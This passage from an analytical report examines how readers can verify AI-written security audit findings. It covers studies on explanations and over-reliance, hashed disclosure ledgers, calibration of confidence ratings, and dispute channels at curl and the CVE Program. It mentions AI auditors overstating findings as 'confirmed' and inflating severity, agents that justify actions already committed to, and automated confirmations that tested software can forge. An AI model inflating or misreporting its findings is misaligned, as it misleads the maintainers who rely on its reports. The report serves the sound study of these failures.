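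If the second user sees the invoice, the reader still doesn't know whether the program should allow it. If both users work for the same company, the program's developers may have meant them to share invoices. An outside party can't settle this by repeating the test. A refusal from the server isn't conclusive either, because the test account may have lacked a permission that ordinary users have.

Only a rule about who may see invoices can settle whether the finding is correct. The rule might be in the documentation, or the maintainers might have to supply it. If they accept a fix, they in effect state the rule, so an accepted fix is stronger evidence here than it was for wolfSSL. However, they may have tightened a policy that was deliberately loose. In an access-control finding, the auditor should therefore quote the rule that the program supposedly breaks and give its source. If the auditor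 inferred the rule from a similar function, the reader should check that inference before setting up test accounts.

### When explanations help

AI-written findings nearly always come with a fluent explanation, whatever other evidence they include. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not with security findings.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not improve accuracy. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews,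 the explanation highlighted influential words or passages.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, though, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%, possibly because most people could see these particular mistakes for themselves.

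Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much work as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

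In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced this over-reliance, since following a line is much easier than solving such a maze. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path changed colour after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

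*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes from results like these that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of study and task and checked whether people with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence may have been enough without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

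They also argue that an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to describe how the AI actually reached its answer. In an audit, a maintainer doesn't need to know how a model came to suspect a function if the report includes a test that exposes the flaw.

The maze examples also show the limits of such a test. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but a valid path may still exist, just as a broken reproducer doesn't show that the code is safe. A valid path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest, because that requires comparing it with the others. Similarly, a reproducer can show that a flaw exists without supporting the auditor's claim that it is severe.

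More recent experiments use language models, whose explanations are far more fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
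|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Wrong answers shown on their own were so persuasive because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when they had sources. Yet 189 of the 308 never opened a source. People answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful.

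People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. A reader of an audit report can also look for contradictions, such as a finding that describes an input as trusted in one paragraph and hostile in the next.

Explanations that lead people to accept more of an AI's answers can help when most of those answers are right. If nine in ten of the answers had been right and people had responded in the same way, adding an explanation would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, though accepting every answer would have scored 90%. Persuasive explanations do the most damage where findings are often wrong, as OSS Scanner's reports to curl were if a finding counts as correct only when the bug is a vulnerability.

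*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who mostly can't check an answer themselves. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems were university entrance questions in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, in one of five versions of the study, with 25 participants per version. People who saw only the answer accepted about 53% of the wrong ones, a figure calculated from the paper's precision and recall. The rate was about 58% when an explanation argued that the answer was right, and about 47% when the explanation gave arguments for and against.

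In the study by Palod and colleagues, people's overall accuracy was 60.4% with either a two-sided explanation or the model's raw reasoning, and 53.8% with the answer alone. With roughly 200 judgements per version, chance could produce a 6.6-point gap. The figures are therefore less clear than the study's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The idea is still easy to try in audit reports, which could state the best reason to think that a finding is wrong.

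Other results from 2026 differ on how much harm explanations do. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents, using the full source text, retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) tested people on fact-checking and let them open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every version of the task, though less often when they also had an explanation.

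*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later account of the same fact-checking study, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. They could open two short passages with a click, which takes less effort than reading the web pages that most of Kim's participants ignored. That may be why explanations did less harm in this study, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

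This suggests putting the evidence next to each claim in an audit report, with a link to the exact lines of code and the command that runs the reproducer. As with the written maze directions, a careful reader could follow a long written walkthrough of the code, but many readers won't.

### What a sealed record proves

While the evidence for a finding is still secret, readers of Anthropic's ledger have only its hash, or fingerprint. Anthropic (2026) sets out the procedure, which works as follows:

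1. Anthropic writes a record of the finding. It has fields for the project, the code version, the location, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings so far, among other things. Fields that are unknown or deliberately left out are marked as empty.
2. It puts the record into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them, so that the same content always produces exactly the same file.
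3. It runs the file through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which produces a hash of 128 characters. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second record with the same one.
4. It publishes the hash and the date before it notifies the maintainer. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.
5. After sending the report to the maintainer, it adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date to the ledger.
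6. When the disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the record along with the project's name and the kind of flaw.
7. A reader downloads the record, runs it through the same formula and compares the result with the hash in the ledger.

If the two match, the text existed when the hash appeared and nobody has changed it since. For instance, Anthropic couldn't lower a "high" rating in the record after a maintainer objected to it. If the outside firm revises its own rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

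A matching hash doesn't show that a flaw is real, because the record of an imaginary flaw would also match its hash. It doesn't prove the discovery date in the record either, since Anthropic writes that date itself. Readers also have to take Anthropic's word for when the hash appeared, unless somebody kept a copy of the ledger from that time, for example in a web archive.

The sealed record contains a separate hash of the reproducer but not the reproducer itself. Someone who later obtains the reproducer can use the hash to confirm that it is the original file, but until then they can't run it to test the finding.

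A publisher could also cheat by publishing hashes of hundreds of guesses and revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes, even for findings it withdraws, makes this harder because readers can count the entries it never reveals.

### Who checked the finding first?

Readers who can't test the evidence themselves may have to rely on somebody else's check. The easiest check is to have the model that produced a finding review it again, but this can be unreliable. In the curl report from May, the model had labelled five vulnerabilities "confirmed", and the maintainers accepted one. A model that misunderstood a project's documentation the first time is likely to misunderstand it again.

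Cloudflare says an agent allowed to grade its own findings will approve all of them, so it has a separate agent try to disprove each one. This second agent can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare uses one model for its whole discovery stage, so both agents seem to run on the same model. A different model then rechecks the surviving findings against the current code and considers whether an attacker could reach the flaws in Cloudflare's live systems.

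The benefit of a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 100 false findings go through a first model and 20 pass. If a second model also passes one false finding in five, independently of the first, four will remain. If the models share mistakes and the second passes half of those 20, ten will remain. Cloudflare reports that different models find different bugs in the same code, and Unit 42's experiment with NOVA showed the same thing. This is encouraging, but models that search differently may still make the same mistakes about what counts as a vulnerability.

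By June 2026, Cloudflare's discovery stage had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 (58%) passed validation. The rest included rejected findings, duplicates, and findings that a person still had to reproduce. Findings from another system brought the total that had passed to 13,841. The next stage removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings as low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for Cloudflare's engineers.

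The later checks set aside about 14% of the distinct findings that reached them, partly because the second model had information about Cloudflare's live systems. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the first model was wrong. Cloudflare says its initial rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which it credits to giving the agents better background information. But the rate would fall in the same way if the validator had become more lenient. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking a random sample of accepted and rejected findings by hand, and Cloudflare reports no results from such a check. It also says it can't estimate how many vulnerabilities the system misses.

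Automated confirmation can also fail. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) shows that the software being tested can often forge the evidence behind a "confirmed" label.

Cloudflare's people review each proposed fix towards the end of the process, before it goes live. GitHub Security Lab, which looks for flaws in other people's open-source projects, has a researcher check every finding before a maintainer sees it. Stöckli told Help Net Security that the researcher decides both whether the bug is real and whether it is worth reporting as a vulnerability. OSS Scanner did badly on the second judgement at curl. Each GitHub report includes a clear proof of concept, and the researchers usually send it from their own accounts, so the maintainer has a named person to ask. They also help write and test the fix.

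Stöckli believes this combination contributes to the lab's fix rate of 95%. The figure is the lab's own, and he doesn't say how many reports it covers or over what period. It also doesn't measure precision, because maintainers sometimes fix harmless bugs and leave real vulnerabilities alone. The lab generally filters out low-severity findings, which maintainers are most likely to disagree with, and its help with the repair must raise the rate too.

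Even so, a maintainer has good reason to open one of these reports before an unreviewed one. The researcher has already spent time on it and would have to answer for a mistake. If the finding depends on an unwritten access rule, the maintainer can explain the rule to someone who will withdraw or correct the report.

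## Do confidence ratings, warnings and forced checks improve reliance?

A maintainer who can check only some of a report's findings has to choose which ones to doubt. To help, the auditing tool can rate its confidence in each finding, the publisher can add warnings, and the maintainer's team can require reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In experiments, each of these measures has reduced over-reliance under some conditions, though sometimes only by making people more sceptical of correct answers too.

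### Confidence and severity

Confidence is how likely a finding is to be right, and severity is how much harm the flaw could do if the finding is right. An auditor can be almost certain of a trivial flaw and doubtful about a disastrous one, so neither rating can replace the other.

Products are inconsistent in how they present severity and confidence ratings. One example is Claude Security, Anthropic's service for scanning a company's own code. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, says that Claude attaches a confidence rating to every result, and the product page, *Claude Security*, says that findings come with both ratings. But the fields listed in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* in late October 2026 include severity and no confidence rating. The closest field, "Why Claude believes it", argues for the finding by describing the attack, its preconditions and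 its impact, but doesn't tell the reader how often such arguments are right. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate plugin for programmers does give each finding both ratings.

A single scale can also mix the two ideas. An earlier version of Anthropic's support article, from the same month, allowed a finding to be rated low because it lacked "a concrete demonstrated attack path". That describes weak evidence, so a "low" label could mean either a minor flaw or a serious one that nobody had demonstrated. The newer criteria drop this clause and define severity by who can exploit the flaw, under what conditions and with what result.

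A severity label alone also hides doubt. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates a database attack critical although the attack extracted no data. The software that runs the model has to treat the label as certain, so the client receives an inflated report. The paper proposes asking the model for the probability of a specific fact, such as a 92% chance that the exposed data contains secrets, and calculating the severity from that. This would partly address Garrity's objection to unexplained severity ratings.

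A confidence score can look exact without being based on measured accuracy. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for AI agent software that blocks on findings with a score of at least 0.92, warns from 0.60 and suppresses anything below 0.30. More than 20 rules adjust the scores. The scanner reached 98.5% precision on artificial test cases, but that overall figure doesn't show whether findings scored 0.92 are right 92% of the time.

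### Measuring calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated if, among all the findings that an auditor gives a 90% chance of being right, 90% are right. The usual measure of how far an auditor falls short is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the findings into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of the findings:

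ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of findings in group *k*, *N* is the total number of findings, *a*ₖ is the share of the group that proved right and *c*ₖ is the group's average stated confidence. The calculation below uses an invented audit of 100 findings.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
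| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% | | **14.0** |

The calibration error is 14 percentage points. The averages, 78% stated and 68% observed, differ by only 10 points because the auditor's underconfidence about the last group partly offsets its overconfidence about the others.

A low error doesn't make the ratings useful. If the auditor had given every finding a 68% chance, its error would be zero, but the ratings would not separate the more reliable findings from the less reliable ones. Chance also affects the error. In the last row, 10 of 20 findings were right, which is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%, so the row is no evidence that the auditor was wrong to state 40%. The first row is better evidence of a wrong rating, since 40 right out of 50 gives a range of roughly 67% to 89%, well below the stated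 95%.

Calibration also depends on what counts as right. Suppose OSS Scanner had assigned 90% confidence to each of its 45 vulnerability reports to curl. Real bugs made up 91.1% of the reports, so the calibration error is about one percentage point if any real bug counts, but it rises to about 79 points if only vulnerabilities count, because they made up 11.1%. A confidence rating therefore needs a definition, such as the probability that the bug exists, that an attacker can use it, or that the severity is correct.

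### How well calibrated are language models on code?

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, trained seven code models to label C functions as vulnerable or clean and tested them on 2,732 functions. The models were right only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 54% for always choosing the more common label. The researchers tried 13 ways of extracting a confidence or uncertainty score. Calibration error ranged from 1.8 to 48.7 points, depending on the model and method.

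The confidence scores were still useful for sorting answers. For one model, CodeBERT, Rathnasuriya and Yang discarded the least confident answers first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over every possible cut-off. This average was about 75%, compared with 63% for all its answers. They then recalibrated the scores, using past results to learn how often answers with each score had been correct. With one type of score, this cut CodeBERT's calibration error from 12.9 points to 2.2 but left the 75% average almost unchanged.

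That result follows from the arithmetic. In the invented audit, recalibration would relabel the three groups 80%, 60% and 50%. These labels would be more accurate, but the groups would stay in the same order, so a maintainer with time for ten checks would pick the same ten findings. The new labels would mainly help the maintainer decide whether ten checks were enough. Rathnasuriya and Yang's models are much weaker than current auditors and ran no reproducers, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about today's products.

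*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined the related question of how accurately models estimate the security of their own code. Three older models wrote programs and estimated the chance that each program was secure. On small self-contained tasks, the average calibration error was between about 16 and 46 points, depending on the model and on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used. On tasks in real repositories, it was about 70 points or more for all three models.

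Some of the measured overconfidence on the small tasks probably comes from the scoring. The researchers asked each model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but then counted code that failed those tests as insecure, so a model could answer correctly and still lose points.

Newer models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a test of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two models gave better probabilities on multiple-choice questions than the only human tester in the comparison.

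Security audits have features that tend to make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and can be underconfident on the easiest, so ratings may be most inflated for the subtle flaws that readers are least able to judge. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. Audits are also long, and a survey cited in the same paper reports that stated confidence becomes more inflated as material accumulates in the model's context. If so, it may be better to get the rating from a fresh session that sees only the finding and the code.

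Anthropic publishes no figures on how often findings at each confidence level prove right, either for the Claude Security service or for the plugin, and no other supplier of AI audits seems to publish them. Anthropic's outside firms have given verdicts on thousands of findings, which would be plenty to calculate these figures if the company also recorded the model's confidence when it made each finding. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) shows that labelled past answers like these can turn crude uncertainty scores into better confidence estimates, even without access to the model's internals. A usable table would need about 100 verdicts per confidence level. If 95 out of 100 were right, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

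### What readers do with stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated confidence rating may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence on each case made people's trust follow its reliability more closely, but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that accuracy may also depend on whether the person knows something the model doesn't. Maintainers often do, because they know what the project is meant to guarantee its users, but downstream users usually don't.

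Language models more often express doubt in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. The questions were multiple-choice and short-answer, and the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. People who saw a model's ordinary explanation overestimated the model's accuracy, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

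The researchers then changed the wording so that explanations expressed more or less certainty, in line with the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This is encouraging because it required no extra work from the reader, but it relied on the internal scores being informative. Siddiq and Santos's team found that similar scores were nearly useless for security, with a calibration error of about 80 points.

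The effect of length bears more directly on audits. Stenberg complains that AI reports are too long, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were wrong. A publisher could shorten its reports without waiting for better confidence scores.

The way uncertainty is phrased also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubt, such as the phrase in the title, made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Audit reports mostly use impersonal language, so a phrase such as "this may be exploitable" could affect readers less than the auditor hopes.

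### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach changes when people see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that interrupt quick agreement. Participants decided for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, had to wait for it, or had to click to request it. The 199 participants replaced ingredients in meals to make them healthier. For comparison, some worked without AI or with an AI that showed its answer and explanation immediately.

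The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and explanation immediately, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The low ratings are a practical problem because a volunteer maintainer can stop using a tool that feels like a chore.

A later test with specialists was less favourable. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down. The estimates are rough with only 19 people, but they suggest that experts who commit to an answer may defend it instead of weighing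 the AI's evidence. In an audit, a maintainer who has just called a piece of code safe might do the same.

Audits pose a further difficulty, because the radiologists could examine an X-ray without knowing what the AI had found, whereas a finding is itself the AI's judgement that something is wrong. By the time a maintainer reads the location, the AI has already directed their attention. Two parts of the work can still come first:

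- The team can hide the scanner's severity rating until the maintainer has given one. This costs almost nothing, and it also produces an independent rating that the team can compare with the scanner's.
- Before opening the report, the maintainers can write down which parts of the program worry them most. They then compare that list with the scope statement and examine whatever the audit skipped or passed as clean.

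The second step targets omission errors, which increased the most in Bono's phishing trial. Nobody seems to have tested either step with audit reports.

Making people approve each finding before work can proceed is a much weaker measure, because a person can click "approve" without reading anything. The literature-review tool that Islam and colleagues studied had such checkpoints, yet many respondents would still have trusted its output unchecked. It is better to require something that only a real check produces, such as the reproducer's output on the maintainer's own build, or the line where hostile input enters the program.

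Forced checks have also been useful when the reader is another AI. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models C and C++ functions to audit, along with notes from a static analyser, some of which were false. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Bono's analysts showed a similar imbalance.

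Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion did not reliably help. The best such instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. A separate step compared each note with the code, then showed the auditing model which notes were false. In a test on 300 unseen pairs of functions, this step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. Liu and Gao conclude that developers of such systems should verify an analyser's guarantees before a model relies on them. The results may not apply to human readers, but they are a reason to check the reassuring parts of a report as well as the alarming ones.

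### Warnings and practice with errors

Most AI products carry a general disclaimer that the output may contain mistakes, but the evidence on whether such disclaimers work is mixed. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers to questions, some of which contained invented facts. A warning that the answers might be inaccurate helped people notice the invented facts and did not significantly lower their belief in the genuine answers.

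*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts, and leaving the reader to work out the final answer. The 400 participants did logic problems and visual estimation tasks on their own, then answered again after seeing the advice. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

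Nahar's participants rated how accurate a text seemed, while Bo's decided whether to change an answer to a hard problem. Handling an audit finding is closer to Bo's task.

When most findings are right, a general warning can make readers reject more real vulnerabilities than mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical audit, 90 of the 100 findings were right. If a disclaimer made readers reject one in ten of the findings they would have accepted, they would avoid one mistake and lose nine real vulnerabilities. If the warning appeared only on the 40 findings without a reproducer, nine of which were wrong, the same rejection rate would avoid 0.9 mistakes on average and lose about three real vulnerabilities. The specific warning would do better still if it led readers to check those findings instead of discarding them.

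A warning has to mark the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with some parts highlighted. Highlighting the parts the model had assigned a low probability was no better than no highlighting, but highlighting the parts a programmer was most likely to need to change led to faster work and more targeted edits. An audit finding could similarly flag the claim most likely to be wrong, with a note such as "this assumes that outsiders can supply the configuration file". A maintainer can often check such a claim in a minute.

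Users can also practise on the tool's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The study was small, and thorough checking doesn't guarantee that people catch the error. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review concluded that practice alone is not enough.

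Training material for audits is easy to find. curl's published verdicts include documented limitations reported as flaws and a "fix" that would have created a vulnerability. A team adopting a scanner could work through a dozen such cases before reading its own results. This training would become outdated as models change, and it would cover false positives better than misses. To practise on misses, the team could scan an old version of its own code and see which known flaws the scanner misses.

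### When nobody on the team can check

Most of these measures work by getting people to make an effort they would otherwise skip. They suit findings that are tedious to check, such as those that require tracing a long data flow or spending an afternoon building a reproducer. Maintainers have the skills to do these checks, so experiments in which participants could work out the answer themselves are a reasonable guide to how maintainers behave.

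Extra effort doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge. A product manager whose software contains wolfSSL can't judge whether its ARIA encryption reuses nonces, however long a form makes them wait. If the form requires a verdict first, the manager will have to guess, and may then stick to that guess, as Fogliato's study of radiologists suggests. A disclaimer would make the manager trust every finding a little less without showing which ones deserve less trust. A forced step should ask for something the manager can find out, such as whether the product enables ARIA or who could review the claim.

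Of these measures, only a confidence rating can inform a reader who can't check a finding, because others have checked earlier findings. The rating therefore has to be well calibrated. An outside party should measure its calibration, because the product manager gets too little feedback to notice if findings rated "95%" keep turning out to be wrong. Calibration also has to be measured on similar code, since a model may be less accurate on a bank's private software than on open-source libraries but just as confident.

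Confidence ratings also cover only the findings an audit reported. An auditor could also rate each file it passed as clean, giving the chance that a serious flaw remains, so that readers could see which clean results are less certain. Planted flaws, which can test an audit's coverage, could also test the accuracy of these estimates.

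## How do wrong findings get corrected?

Even a well-calibrated audit contains some wrong findings, and people may act on one before anybody notices the mistake. A correction channel lets someone dispute a finding and get it changed or withdrawn, with the change visible to others. It needs six things:

- A stable identifier, so that everyone is discussing the same finding even after its title or severity changes.
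- A way to object that is open to the people likely to notice the error.
- Someone with the authority to decide. Otherwise the two sides can go on disagreeing forever.
- A deadline, because users tend to treat a finding as true while an objection is pending.
- A visible record of what changed and why.
- Notice to people who acted on the old version, since few of them will come back to look.

None of the four channels in the table has all six. The last column covers the security scans companies must pass to accept payment cards.

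| | curl's public issues | Anthropic's ledger | CVE records | Payment-card scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Issue number | Hash, then a finding number | CVE number | Item in one customer's report |
| Who can object | Anyone | Maintainers, about severity | Anyone | The scanned company |
| Who decides | curl's maintainers | Anthropic, which usually defers to maintainers on severity | The body that issued the number, then those above it | An engineer at the scanning company |
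| Deadline | None | None for corrections | Set by a dispute policy | In practice, the next quarterly scan |
| Record of the change | Public discussion and label | Marked entry, with a date and sometimes a reason | Tag or rejection, with an explanation | Evidence seen only by those involved |
| Notice to others | People following the issue | Ledger updates | "Disputed" tag, which program members must display | None |

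### Public argument at curl

Since 26 October 2026, curl has told people to report suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. In the process that Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* describes, a maintainer labels the issue ASSESS, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. The maintainers then replace that label with LOW, MEDIUM or NONE. NONE means the problem is an ordinary bug or its risk is too small even for low severity. Anyone who disagrees can ask for a reassessment, and the maintainers may reopen the question if the argument is convincing.

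A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE number and an advisory. The number is public immediately, but curl doesn't send the details to the CVE database until it releases the fixed version, possibly several weeks later. Most security tools get their data on the flaw from that database, so outsiders have those weeks to contest the severity rating before it spreads to other tools. Changing the one severity label on GitHub is much easier than correcting every copy later. Outsiders can also check the proposed fix before the release. Stenberg says researchers with AI tools already search each batch of curl fixes for omissions, but until now they had to wait for the release.

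Publicity helps attackers too, so curl still handles high and critical reports in private. The most serious findings therefore get the least outside scrutiny before publication. These are a small minority, since the maintainers could quickly rate over 90% of submissions in recent years as below high severity.

curl adopted this procedure because its maintainers were overloaded, not to make corrections easier. Stenberg doesn't expect the work per report to shrink, but he hopes that more people will share it. It is too early to know whether they will. In July 2026 curl had accepted no vulnerability reports at all, so that its maintainers could rest. Any channel run by volunteers can close in the same way.

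### Withdrawn entries in Anthropic's ledger

When Anthropic withdraws a finding whose details are still secret, the ledger entry keeps its hash and date and appears struck through. If the details are already public, the full page normally stays up, marked as withdrawn, with the date and sometimes the reason. Anthropic can also take down a published report. The page then keeps the identifiers but no longer shows the text or the sealed record, so readers can see that Anthropic withdrew a finding but not what the finding was.

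Smaller mistakes also stay visible. An incorrect advisory number remains on the page, struck through. An incorrect patch date also remains there, worded as a correction, but the ledger's data file moves it to a separate field, so programs that read the usual field no longer pick it up.

The label "withdrawn" is less informative because it covers more than retractions. Only a retraction suggests that the model was wrong about a flaw, and readers can't tell whether a withdrawn entry is a retraction unless it gives a reason.

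Anthropic's disclosure policy also has no procedure for a maintainer to dispute whether a reported flaw exists, although Anthropic generally defers to maintainers who disagree about severity. A maintainer can reply to the report, but won't know who will decide whether to withdraw the finding, or when. For reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic will aim to refer a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, and to publish it when the disclosure period ends. A false finding sent to an inactive project could therefore become public because nobody was there to object.

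Corrections can also change the published totals. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, which lowered three totals: all reports sent to maintainers, reports sent without outside review, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. In its note, Anthropic names the three totals and gives the reason for the change, but not how much each total fell, so readers need the October figures to work that out.

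### Disputes over CVE records

The CVE catalogue has a more formal procedure. Nearly 500 organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, issue numbers for vulnerabilities in their own areas. Many, including curl, are software suppliers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, allow anyone to dispute whether a vulnerability exists, whether it should have a number, or what its record contains. The parties should first try to agree among themselves. If they can't, the dispute goes to the responsible numbering authority and then, if necessary, to the bodies that supervise it.

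If an objection succeeds, the numbering authority can correct the record or reject it, which withdraws the CVE number. The authority must explain any rejection. If the disagreement continues, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

Under the rules, a numbering authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number so that people can refer to the issue. This makes real vulnerabilities less likely to go unrecorded, but it also lets in more false positives, which somebody then has to dispute.

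People can also appeal when a supplier refuses to issue a CVE number. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes the first such case against the curl project. A researcher found that curl wrongly accepted certain certificates for hostnames that begin with a dot. Such names are not allowed in the public naming system, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's machine or network. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided the risk was too small for a CVE number.

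The researcher appealed to MITRE, the organisation at the top of that part of the hierarchy, and the dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. curl explained its reasons, and gave almost the same answer when MITRE asked again on 28 May and 15 June. MITRE ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, 134 days after the dispute arrived.

The CVE Program's earlier dispute policy (2022) gave each level three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide, with extensions if necessary. The program replaced that policy in July 2025, so those deadlines may not have applied to curl's case. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), it made the change in response to complaints that the process was a "black box". curl's experience suggests that the process still wasn't easy to follow from outside.

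Suppliers don't always win disputes over whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe one in which another numbering authority disagreed with the supplier and published the record. Stenberg says curl doesn't simply dismiss all low-severity reports because somebody else will issue a CVE number if curl refuses one for a real vulnerability. The right to appeal protects users from a careless supplier, but it also makes overworked maintainers deal with minor flaws they would rather ignore.

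### Disputes over payment-card scans

Companies that take card payments have their internet-facing systems scanned by an Approved Scanning Vendor, a security company certified under the card industry's rules. These are mostly conventional scans, not AI audits, but the customers also receive findings from a tool they don't control. A wrong finding can be expensive, because any vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher fails the scan.

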